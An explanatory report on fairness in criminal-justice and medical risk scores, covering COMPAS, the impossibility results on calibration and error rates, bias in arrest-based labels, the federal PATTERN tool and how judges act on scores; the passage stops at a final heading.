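ProPublica defined fairness by error rates and Northpointe defined it by predictive value, so both could be right about COMPAS. When two groups have different base rates, an imperfect tool cannot meet both definitions at once. Researchers proved this in 2016, and the result also applies to a hospital score, or to a judge who sorts people without a score. Researchers still disagree about which definition matters most and about the downsides of enforcing one.

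### Five criteria

Each of the main criteria requires something to be the same in every group.

| Criterion | What must be the same in each group |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The share of all people whom the tool flags |
| Equal error rates | The false positive rate and the false negative rate |
| Equal predictive value | The share of flagged people who have the outcome |
| Calibration within groups | The share of people with the outcome at each score |
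| Same threshold | The estimated risk at which the decision changes |

Computer scientists also call equal selection rates "demographic parity" or "statistical parity", and equal error rates "equalized odds".

Calibration does not guarantee equal predictive values across groups, as *Fair prediction with disparate impact* points out, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose that in every group, 50% of people who score 6 and 80% of people who score 9 have the outcome. If the tool flags people with either score, the group with a larger share of 9s among its flagged members will have the higher predictive value.

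### Why unequal base rates force a choice

Chouldechova's proof rests on one equation, which follows from counting people. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number with the outcome is pN, and the tool correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them, where FNR is the false negative rate. If PPV is the positive predictive value, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for each correctly flagged one. Multiplying these gives the number of wrongly flagged people. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

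FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ too. The table shows an example in which both groups have a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
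| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

A court could equalize the false positive rates by wrongly flagging 280 people in group B instead of 120. But then only 180 of the 460 flagged people in group B would have the outcome, so "high risk" would mean a 60% chance in group A and a 39% chance in group B. The court could instead keep both predictive values at 60% and lower group A's false positive rate to 17%, but the tool would then have to miss 74% of the people in group A who have the outcome, compared with 40% in group B.

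A more accurate tool would make the gap smaller. With a PPV of 90% and an FNR of 10%, the false positive rates would be 10% and 4%. Their ratio would not change, because it depends only on the base rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem about the scores themselves. They set three conditions:

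- The score is calibrated in a strict sense, so that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 30% have the outcome, and so on for every score.
- People with the outcome have the same average score in both groups.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in both groups.

No score can meet all three conditions unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

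A little algebra shows why the definitions conflict. Let p be a group's base rate, y the average score of people with the outcome, and x the average score of people without it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so p = py + (1 − p)x, which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). This gives x = 1 − y for a base rate of 50% and x = 0.43 × (1 − y) for a base rate of 30%. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so both equations must hold. They can do so only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, the equations are the same and the conflict disappears. Giving everyone a score equal to the base rate would then meet all three conditions, though a judge would learn nothing about any individual from it.

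Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

A useful score can have unequal error rates even when groups have equal base rates. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues simulated two groups with the same average risk, one of which had more people at very high risk (*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, 2017). A single threshold produced more detentions and a higher false positive rate in that group.

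### Which measure should count?

The argument for equal error rates concerns people who would not reoffend. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that if these people get higher scores in one group than in another, they have done nothing to deserve it. Chouldechova shows how this difference leads to unequal punishment. If a high-risk label adds 30 days in jail, then with the false positive rates in the table above, people who would not have reoffended spend an average of 12 extra days in jail in group A and 5 in group B.

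Supporters of calibration reply that without it, a judge would have a reason to treat defendants with the same score differently by race.

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that equality of false positive rates is not a measure of fairness. If that is right, giving up this equality to keep calibration does not make a tool less fair.

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) object that error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group, so they can differ even when a court applies the same rule to everyone. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose a court knows each person's exact risk and detains everyone whose risk is at least 50%. Group A has 500 people with a 60% risk and 500 with a 20% risk, while group B has 200 people with a 60% risk and 800 with a 20% risk. Of the people the court detains, 40% would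 not have reoffended, which is 200 people in group A and 80 in group B. The false positive rate, the share of people who would not have reoffended but were detained, is 33% in group A (200 of 600) and 11% in group B (80 of 720).

The false positive rate can also fall without anyone being better off. Suppose the police start arresting more people from group A for minor drug offences. This adds 500 defendants with a 20% risk of reoffending, and the court releases them all. Group A's false positive rate falls from 33% to 20%, because the group now has 1,000 defendants who would not reoffend and the court still wrongly detains 200 of them.

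Corbett-Davies and Goel's findings from Broward County weaken another argument for equal error rates, that they would push developers to collect better data on the group with more errors. They found that a model of violent rearrest was slightly better at ranking Black defendants by risk than white defendants, even though its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants. They could also equalise the rates by discarding information about Black defendants until the model ranked them barely better than chance.

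Calibration has a serious weakness too, because a calibrated score can hide deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. Black and white defendants reoffend at the same rate, 20%, and the court detains anyone with a risk above 30%. The official uses criminal records to sort Black defendants into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, but ignores white defendants' records and gives them all 20%. Every score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains only Black defendants. Banks could discriminate in a similar way by judging loan applicants only by their neighbourhood.

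Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore favour using the most accurate risk estimates available and applying the same threshold to everyone. The threshold depends on how the benefit of preventing a crime compares with the harm of detention. If preventing a violent crime does four times as much good as detaining one person does harm, a court should detain people whose risk is at least 25%. On this view, the impossibility results show only that several flawed criteria conflict with each other.

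Their rule needs accurate estimates of the right outcome, and arrest records may not provide them. The rule also assumes that detention does the same harm to everyone. They acknowledge that if detaining Black defendants does more harm to society, their reasoning could justify a higher threshold for detaining them.

### The same measures in medical screening

Suppose the two groups of 1,000 in the worked example are patients, and flagged patients get a blood test for a disease. Healthy people in group A are more than twice as likely to be tested as those in group B, but an unnecessary blood test does much less harm than an unnecessary stay in jail. The false negative rate matters more here, and it is 40% in both groups. Equal selection rates would be a poor goal, because testing 300 people in group A instead of 500 would probably miss more of its sick patients.

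In diabetes screening, leaving race out of a risk score makes it less fair by some measures. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* describes a risk model that does not use race, with a screening threshold of 1.5%, in line with current US guidelines. About 2% of Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1% have diabetes, compared with just under 1.5% of white patients with an estimated risk of 2%. The model would therefore skip these Asian patients, whose actual risk is above the threshold, and screen these white patients, whose actual risk is just below it. About one million Asian American adults have an estimated risk of 1%. The model also underestimates risk for Black and Hispanic patients.

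*Designing equitable algorithms* (2023) finds the same pattern and reports that including race in the model corrects the estimate for Asian patients. It would probably give more healthy Asian patients an unnecessary test, so it could widen the gap in false positive rates even as it helped the group. The argument for including race is stronger for diabetes than for lung tests, because doctors can check whether a patient has diabetes but have no independent standard for lung function.

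### What thresholds and constraints cost

Developers can try to enforce a fairness criterion at several stages. Before training, they can change the inputs or scores, for example by converting them into percentiles within each racial group. During training, they can add a constraint so that the model is as accurate as possible while keeping the chosen measure equal across groups. After training, they can leave the model alone and adjust its decisions. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, took this last approach and made some decisions at random to equalise both error rates. A calibrated score can meet one error-rate condition, but *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios* explains that this essentially requires randomising some predictions. Two people with identical records could then get different results.

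Using a different threshold for each group avoids the need for random decisions. Corbett-Davies and colleagues proved that, among rules that equalise detention rates or false positive rates, such thresholds prevent the most violent crime for a given amount of detention. A single threshold for all groups prevents even more, so they used records of 3,377 Broward County defendants to estimate how much more violent crime each fairness criterion would allow. They trained a new model to predict arrests for violent crime within two years and set every rule to detain 30% of defendants.

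| Requirement | Detainees whom a single threshold would release | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of earlier convictions | 10% | 4% |

The single threshold also had a drawback, because it detained 40% of Black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among defendants with no later arrest for violence, it detained 32% of Black defendants and 14% of white defendants.

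Unequal thresholds can harm both groups. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that if the best single threshold in Broward County were 25%, equal false positive rates would require thresholds of 17% for white defendants and 31% for Black defendants. (Their text reverses these two figures, but their argument only works in this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants below the 25% threshold and release some Black defendants above it. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, Black communities would suffer much of the resulting harm. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, a later version of that paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude more generally that common fairness criteria typically lead to policies that are worse than an available alternative by every goal considered.

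### A challenge to the cost estimates

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, argue that such estimates measure how well a model predicts arrests, but courts want to predict crimes. A fairness constraint may make a model worse at predicting arrests. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of that lost accuracy came from predicting how police behave rather than who commits crimes.

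The article first looks for bias in 60,789 COMPAS scores from ProPublica's data. It compares Black people with otherwise similar people using three methods, which weight the records, match them, or sort them with a machine-learning model. Black people's scores were 12% to 19% higher. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, although the article reports adjusting for criminal history, its list of variables includes no count of earlier arrests or convictions.

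The researchers then trained a standard logistic regression on the same data. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to be rated high risk in the original scores and 2.66 times as likely in the new model's predictions. The article concludes that common AI models amplify bias. But the new model learned to reproduce COMPAS scores, so the result does not show that COMPAS itself amplified the bias in the data its developers used.

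To test what is lost when a model is made fairer, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a series of models under increasingly strict requirements for equal selection rates. They compared the most accurate model with the most equal one, using rearrest records corrected for the mistake Barenstein found. The article uses "positive" to mean low risk, so the table restates its results in the terms used for COMPAS above.

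| | Black, standard model | Black, equal selection | Others, standard model | Others, equal selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People tested | 621 | 621 | 623 | 623 |
| Flagged as high risk | 218 | 14 | 82 | 9 |
| Wrongly flagged | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Rearrested but not flagged | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |

The constrained model produced almost no false positives, but only because it flagged almost nobody. In both groups, it missed about 95% of the people who were arrested again. A court that followed it would release nearly everyone, which may be a defensible policy but doesn't require a risk score.

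Requiring equal error rates instead had a milder effect. The number of Black people wrongly flagged fell from 96 to 27, while the number rearrested but not flagged rose from 62 to 133. The gap in false positive rates between Black people and others shrank from 17 percentage points to 5.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say the extra missed arrests are not necessarily a drawback, because arrest is a biased measure of reoffending. This is a good reason not to treat every missed arrest as a missed crime. But the data don't include crimes that did not lead to arrest, so the experiment cannot show how many of these people reoffended. Missed arrests also rose by 47 among people who were not Black, and bias against Black people cannot explain that increase.

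The two studies also measure different policies. Corbett-Davies and colleagues kept the number of detainees fixed, so meeting a fairness criterion meant detaining some lower-risk people in place of higher-risk ones. The models in the later study could flag fewer people, and much of the change came from doing so.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai have a second argument that does not depend on biased arrest data. Citing work by Emily Black and others, they point out that several models can usually predict an outcome about equally well while affecting racial groups differently. A developer can then choose the least unequal model with little or no loss of accuracy. A tool's racial gap may therefore be larger than it needs to be, although the impossibility theorem still applies.

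### Changing who is eligible for detention

A court can also change which defendants it considers for detention. In *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019), Picard, Watkins and colleagues simulated the use of a risk tool on more than 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. They built the tool only for research, using nine factors that included age, sex, earlier convictions and missed hearings, but not race. It sorted people into five categories by their risk of a new arrest within two years.

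The base rates were 43% for Black defendants, 34% for Hispanic defendants and 26% for white defendants. In the same order, rearrest rates were almost equal in the highest category, at 72%, 71% and 70%, but differed more in the middle category, at 39%, 33% and 26%. If the city had detained everyone in the top two categories, the false positive rates would have been 23%, 17% and 10%. The pattern found in Broward County therefore also appeared in this city, with a different tool.

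Picard and colleagues rejected thresholds that differ by race. Courts would have to decide each defendant's race, and the rule would face a constitutional challenge. They compared race-neutral rules instead:

| Who is detained | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual outcome of judges' bail decisions | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Everyone in the top two risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Everyone in the highest risk category | 22% | 16% | 10% |
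| People in the top two categories charged with a violent felony or domestic violence | 13% | 14% | 13% |

Detaining only the highest category would reduce detention for every group, but Black defendants would still be about twice as likely as white defendants to be detained. Combining the charge with the risk score would almost eliminate the racial gap and cut total detention by about half. Using the charge alone would not do this, since detaining everyone with such a charge would give detention rates of 21%, 19% and 15%.

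The researchers report that the combined rule also nearly closed the gap in false positive rates, at 16% for Black and Hispanic defendants and 14% for white defendants. These figures are hard to reconcile with the detention rates, which are the safer evidence. Most people in the top two categories had a new arrest, so the rule should have detained a smaller share of people without a new arrest than of defendants overall. The researchers also did not estimate how many new crimes would follow from releasing high-risk people with other charges, so the combined rule's effect on crime is unknown.

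## Do arrest records carry racial bias into risk scores?

ProPublica, Northpointe and most later researchers judged COMPAS by new arrests, because courts have no record of crimes that the police never discovered. If police are more likely to arrest members of one group for the same conduct, a score that predicts arrests accurately will overstate that group's risk of committing crimes. There is good evidence of this problem for drug offences, but the evidence for violent crime is mixed, and in some places the error is probably in the opposite direction. Arrest records also affect criminal history, an input that explains most of the racial gap in one federal risk score.

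### When arrests and crimes diverge

Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B. In each group, half the people have a 60% chance of committing a new crime and the other half have a 20% chance, so the two groups offend at the same rate. The police arrest half of the offenders in group A but a quarter of those in group B.

| | Group A, riskier half | Group A, safer half | Group B, riskier half | Group B, safer half |
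|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit a new crime | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Have a new arrest | 30% | 10% | 15% | 5% |

A tool trained to predict arrests can learn this difference without data on anyone's group, for instance from earlier arrests, which will also be more common in group A. If its estimates are exactly right, its scores are the percentages in the bottom row. These scores are calibrated, but they average 20% in group A and 10% in group B. A court that detained everyone with a score of 20% or more would detain 500 people from group A and nobody from group B.

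Standard validation cannot reveal this problem because it compares the scores with arrests, and here the two match perfectly. A larger sample would only give more precise estimates of the same arrest rates.

Validation can also make an even-handed rule look unfair. Suppose the court instead flagged the riskier half of each group. In both groups, 60% of the flagged people would commit a new crime. An auditor with only arrest records would find positive predictive values of 30% in group A and 15% in group B, and might conclude that the court flagged people in group B too readily. If the court then raised its threshold for group B, it would release people just as dangerous as those it still flagged in group A.

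To find such errors, researchers need evidence about crime that does not depend on arrests, such as reports from victims or from offenders themselves.

### Drug offences and violent crime

People who buy and sell drugs rarely report each other, so drug arrests depend heavily on where the police look. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) cites ample evidence that racial minorities face a higher risk of arrest for drug and traffic offences, which police often find through their own stops and patrols. The disparity is clearest for marijuana, which Black and white Americans have used at similar rates. Tools that predict any new arrest, such as the PSA, include drug arrests in what they predict.

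Many researchers consider arrests for violence much less biased than other arrests, because police have less discretion over whether to make them and victims can often describe the offender. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) cites surveys in which about 60% of robbery victims described their attackers as Black, similar to the share in arrest data.

Some violent offenders may be more likely to be arrested than others even when the totals match. Fogliato's team checked this using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. The table shows how often an incident led to an arrest.

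| Offence | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders had higher arrest rates for every offence, mostly because of where the crimes took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each of these areas, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders, so its low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had a similar effect in Michigan.

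Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why police forces that deal with more Black offenders make fewer arrests. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. Arrest rates were lowest when both the offender and the victim were Black, which fits either explanation.

A tool trained on arrests across Tennessee would therefore tend to underestimate how often people in Memphis, where most of the offenders are Black, commit new assaults. It would also understate the risk from sex offenders compared with people who commit assaults, because few rapes lead to an arrest.

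These findings cover only crimes that the police knew about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent crimes. The data also count most Hispanic people as white, and some police forces may have left out incidents that did not lead to an arrest. By contrast, an earlier study by Lantz and Wenger looked at crimes that Black and white people committed together and found that police were slightly more likely to arrest the Black offenders. Location cannot explain that difference, because the offenders took part in the same incident.

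When Fogliato's team adjusted for the circumstances of each crime, the size and sometimes the direction of the link between race and arrest depended on which incidents they included. This means no single figure can correct arrest data for race.

### How missed crimes affect a fairness audit

*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) proposes a way to test how far a fairness audit's conclusions depend on the accuracy of arrest records. The researcher tries different assumptions about how often arrests misstate offending in each group and sees how the fairness results change. In two criminal justice datasets, assuming even a small bias in the records was enough to cast doubt on the original conclusions.

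In the corrected Broward County data, 55% of Black defendants and 49% of white defendants with a higher COMPAS score had a new arrest. Suppose that 10% of the white defendants without a new arrest had committed a crime that the police missed, and that no Black defendants had. Suppose also that COMPAS had given these white defendants higher scores as often as it did those with a new arrest. About 60% of white defendants with a higher score would then have reoffended, compared with 55% of Black defendants, so the same score would overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'. The police must also have missed some crimes by Black defendants, so the real effect depends on how the rate of missed crime differs between the groups, which arrest records cannot show.

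### Criminal history and other proxies

Unequal policing affects a tool's inputs as well as its label. If police arrest one group's offenders twice as often as another's, two people who behaved the same way will have different arrest records.

Critics disagree about which inputs are most objectionable. Skeem and Lowenkamp contrast the legal scholars Sonja Starr and Bernard Harcourt. Starr accepts the use of criminal history in sentencing because it bears on how much a person is to blame. She objects to the use of employment, education, marital status and finances, which do not bear on blame and which she sees as proxies for poverty and race. Harcourt objects to criminal history itself, which he says "has become a proxy for race".

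The Human Rights Data Analysis Group shares some of Harcourt's concern, warning in *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness* that even validated tools can give skewed results if criminal history reflects systemic inequities. It also cites a 2018 survey in which over 80% of public defenders believed the tools worsened racial disparities, though this is a measure of opinion. Hamilton (2021), in *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race*, reports that the Pretrial Justice Institute, once a prominent supporter of risk assessment, reversed its position on grounds of racial justice.

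The PSA doesn't include social questions, but housing can still affect its scores indirectly, because a homeless defendant may find it harder to get to court and missed hearings add points. One public defender quoted by HRDAG complains that the tools don't account for why someone might miss court.

Employment and neighbourhood can act as proxies in other ways. If employers discriminate against Black applicants, a question about unemployment carries the effect of that discrimination into the score. In a segregated city, an address can reveal a person's likely race. It also indicates how heavily the police patrol the area, so it can help predict arrest even for someone who behaves no differently from anyone else.

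### The federal supervision tool

Skeem and Lowenkamp tested the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers use to decide how closely to supervise people and what help to offer them. Judges do not use it for sentencing. Lowenkamp worked for the court agency that developed the PCRA.

Researchers matched more than 33,000 Black and white people by age, sex and type of offence, and followed everyone for at least a year. In that time, 31% of Black people and 24% of white people had a new arrest, and 9% and 6% had one for violence. In pairs of one person with a new arrest for violence and one without, the first had the higher risk score 72% of the time among Black people and 75% among white people. A given score meant about the same chance of a new arrest in both groups, although it modestly overstated white people's chance of an arrest for violence.

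On average, Black people scored about a third of a standard deviation higher. Criminal history, the largest part of the tool, accounted for 66% of this gap. It is worth up to 9 of the 18 possible points, including up to 3 for the number of earlier arrests.

Skeem and Lowenkamp argue that criminal history is not a proxy for race. By their definition, it would be one only if race alone predicted new arrests as well as race and criminal history together. But criminal history predicts arrests much more strongly than race does. They therefore call it a mediator, meaning that it is related to race and explains much of the link between race and new arrests.

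This is a good answer to the claim that the tool merely sorts people by race, since two people of the same race can have very different records and chances of arrest. But it does not show that the records measure past behaviour fairly. In the example of groups A and B, heavier policing increases both earlier and later arrests in group A. Criminal history would then predict new arrests and explain the gap between the groups, so it could count as a mediator even though both groups offended equally.

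Skeem and Lowenkamp acknowledge that criminal records reflect the decisions of police and prosecutors as well as involvement in crime, so they rely mainly on arrests for violence, which they call "the most unbiased criterion available". The differences between Memphis and Nashville suggest that even arrests for violence can be a misleading measure.

The racial gap in criminal history scores also depends on how a tool counts criminal history. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite an analysis of 21 studies in which scores on one criminal history scale predicted reoffending well but differed very little between Black and white people. On the scales used in four jurisdictions' sentencing guidelines, the gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. Developers may therefore be able to reduce the gap without dropping criminal history. Dropping it from the PCRA could make the tool's predictions less consistent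 between the two groups, because it was the only one of the five parts that related to new arrests in much the same way for both. The other parts tended to overstate white people's risk.

### PATTERN in federal prisons

The First Step Act of 2018 required the federal prison system to assess every prisoner's risk of reoffending. The system uses the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN), which has separate general and violent scales for men and women and does not use race. The general scales predict any new arrest or return to federal custody within three years, excluding arrests for traffic offences other than drunk driving.

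A person's risk level can affect how soon they leave prison. Eligible people earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release or transfer for every 30 days, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn 15. People at medium or high risk must ask the warden to approve the use of their credits, according to GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's audit office.

On PATTERN's general scale for men, criminal history can add up to 40 points, more than any other item. A 35-year-old man gets 21 points for his age. If he has 2 or 3 criminal history points under the prison system's count, PATTERN adds 8, bringing his total to 29, which is low risk. If he has 7 to 9, it adds 24, bringing his total to 45, which is medium risk. Other items, such as prison misconduct and completed courses, can raise or lower the total.

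The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) provides the most detailed recent evidence on race. It covers 40,293 people released in the year to September 2019, before the tool, PATTERN, came into use. Their scores were calculated afterwards from their records. The table shows how much more or less likely each group was to reoffend, by the tool's measure, than white people with the same score. A negative number means PATTERN overstated the group's risk relative to white people.

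| | General scale, men | Violent scale, men | General scale, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 points | +4.9 points | −7.9 points |
| Hispanic | −4.3 points | +1.3 points | −4.4 points |
| Native American | +12.5 points | Not significant | +11.1 points |
| Asian | −9.3 points | Not significant | Not significant |

The general scales overstated risk for Black men and women by more than they had in the previous year's review. The violent scale instead understated Black men's chance of an arrest for violence. Most differences on the violent scale for women were not statistically significant.

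If police are more likely to arrest Black people for drug offences and other minor crimes, the general scale overstates their risk of actual crime by more than these figures suggest. The violent scale's understatement of their risk is also larger than it appears if violence by Black offenders is less likely to lead to an arrest.

Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN's general scale placed 41% of Black men and 19% of white men in the medium or high risk categories. Among men in those categories, 66% of Black men and 72% of white men reoffended. Both differences disadvantage Black men, whereas COMPAS scores in Broward County disadvantaged Black defendants only on the first measure. For Native American men, the larger problem was underestimated risk, since 53% of those rated minimum or low risk reoffended, compared with 26% of white men with those ratings.

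The institute calls these differences its leading concern about the tool, but says there is no simple solution. It notes that PATTERN still ranks people well within each group. In pairs of men of the same race, one who reoffended and one who did not, the general scale rated the man who reoffended as higher risk 75% of the time among Black men and 80% among white men. Some differences in average scores may also reflect real differences in risk, which are often impossible to distinguish from bias in the data.

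In 2023, the prison system began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on using new convictions instead of arrests as the label. This might reduce some of the disparities by excluding arrests that did not lead to a conviction. It would not add crimes that the police missed, and convictions also depend on prosecutors' decisions.

In January 2026, GAO described PATTERN, whose latest version dated from 2022, as still predicting arrests and returns to custody. The law requires a review every year, but the newest one listed that month in the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA* was from August 2024. The next review was due to be the first to include people whom staff had scored with PATTERN before release.

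### Why leaving out race is not enough

PATTERN does not use race, but it still misestimates risk for some racial groups. It gives everyone the same points for the same record, even if that record goes with a lower chance of a new arrest in one group than in another. If the general scale took race into account, it could predict arrest more accurately by lowering Black men's estimated risk and raising Native American men's, but this use of race would draw legal objections.

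Leaving out race can also hide errors in estimating past behaviour from arrest records. Suppose the police make an arrest for half of the crimes committed by group A and a quarter of those committed by group B, and that one man from each group has two earlier arrests. The man from group A has probably committed about four crimes, and the man from group B about eight, but a formula without race gives them the same score. If both continue as before, the man from group B will commit twice as many crimes, but both can expect the same number of new arrests, so the score will look correct. The court cannot see the difference in their behaviour unless it knows how arrest rates differ between the groups.

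Adding race to a model trained on arrests would not correct for racial bias in the arrest records, because the model would learn only how race relates to arrest. To predict crime, its developers would also need to know how often each group's crimes lead to an arrest. Fogliato's team found that this rate depends on the city, the offence and the victim's race, so a single adjustment by race could reduce errors in one place and increase them in another.

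## How do judges and doctors act on the scores?

Because judges and doctors can disregard a risk score, its effect on racial gaps depends on how they use it. The scores should also be compared with decisions people make without them, which have a poor record too. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites a finding that in large US urban areas, Black people charged with felonies are more than 25% more likely than white people to be held in jail while awaiting trial. Most studies of real courts have found that risk scores changed racial gaps little or reduced them, but in some courts the gaps grew. For doctors, the best evidence comes from experiments, in which clinicians often followed biased advice.

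### The promise of better bail decisions

Much of the hope for risk scores comes from a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and four colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on New York City bail cases and estimated what would have happened if the model had decided whom to jail. With the same number of people in jail, crime by released defendants (mostly missed court dates) would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in crime. Either way, the city could also have reduced racial disparities.

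*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and AI advice, explains where these gains came from. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and jail low-risk people who faced serious ones. Stricter judges jailed additional defendants from across the whole range of risk, not just the next riskiest.

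The researchers estimated what jailed defendants would have done if released by comparing strict judges with lenient ones. These judges had similar defendants because the court assigned cases more or less at random. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, the researchers had to try different assumptions. The simulation also replaced judges' decisions entirely with those of a model, which was more complex than the scores most courts use.

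### Less confinement, but a wider gap

*Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, by Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, compared sentences in Broward County, where ProPublica obtained its COMPAS data, from before and after the county adopted the tool. The study used more than 10,000 court records and a statistical model of how judges decide whether to include confinement in a sentence. People whom COMPAS rated low risk were much less likely to be confined than similar people had been before, while people rated high risk were much more likely to be. Overall, confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them grew.

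A risk score can lower confinement rates for both Black and white defendants while creating a gap between them. Suppose a court used to confine 40% of all defendants, whatever their race. After adopting a score, it confines 20% of people with low scores and 60% of people with high scores. If 40% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants score high, the court now confines 36% of Black defendants and 28% of white defendants, a gap of eight percentage points. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether one cares more about the number of Black people confined or about how they fare compared with white people.

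Other changes in the county over the same years could also explain a before-and-after difference. It is also unclear how the scores affected sentences, because Broward used them mainly to decide on release before trial. Part of the effect may have been indirect, since people held in jail before trial are more likely to plead guilty.

### Following the score for some people more than others

The gap grew in Broward because Black and white defendants had different scores, but in Kentucky it grew among people with the same score. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) studied a change in Kentucky's bail law that added a recommendation without changing the risk score.

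From March 2011, Kentucky used 12 questions to give each defendant between 0 and 24 points. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, and having no verified means of support added 1. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges saw only whether the total was low (0–5), moderate (6–13) or high (14–24). About 90% of cases were low or moderate, but judges let only 32% of those defendants go without money bail. In June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for anyone rated low or moderate.

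Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it. People with 13 and 14 points pose almost the same risk, but even before the law, judges saw 13 as "moderate" and 14 as "high", so Albright measured how much the gap in their treatment changed when the recommendation was introduced. Decisions to set no money bail rose by about 50% for people just below the cut-off. A second method, which compared all low and moderate cases with high ones, gave a similar increase of 10 to 15 percentage points.

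Judges had learned nothing new about anyone's risk, so better prediction cannot explain the change. Albright suggests that the recommendation shifted some of the blame from judges to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime.

White defendants benefited more from the recommendation than Black defendants with the same scores, mainly because judges who handled more cases with Black defendants were less likely to follow it. Albright thinks these judges may have felt that the recommendation gave them less political protection in more racially mixed places.

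A racial gap in release rates can appear even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose judges in a state's two counties release 30% of low-risk defendants without bail. After a recommendation to release them all, the rate rises to 35% in county A and 50% in county B. If 70% of the state's low-risk Black defendants and 30% of its low-risk white defendants are in county A, and the rest are in county B, the statewide release rates become 39.5% for Black defendants and 45.5% for white defendants. Auditing the score or any single judge would not reveal this gap.

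Individual judges can also override a score more often for one group. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found signs of this in Virginia, which added risk scores to its sentencing guidelines in the early 2000s, partly to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of jail and prison. People whose scores just qualified them for a recommended alternative to jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than people who just missed qualifying, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of those recommended for an alternative received one.

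Black defendants in Virginia had substantially higher scores than white defendants. Researchers found no evidence that the scores widened racial gaps in sentencing across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length for Black defendants. Racial gaps did grow in the courts where the scores had the most influence, partly because of the difference in scores and partly because judges were more lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score.

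Judges' exceptions can lead to unequal outcomes even when the score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants have the same high score, and the guidelines recommend prison for all of them. If judges make an exception for 20 of the Black defendants and 40 of the white defendants, 80% of the Black defendants and 60% of the white defendants go to prison.

People with the same score may still be in different situations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia's judges also departed from the recommendations according to age, marital status and employment. The researchers see the longer sentences for Black defendants as a possible sign of bias among judges, but facts known only to the judges could explain some of the difference.

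### Are overrides mistakes?

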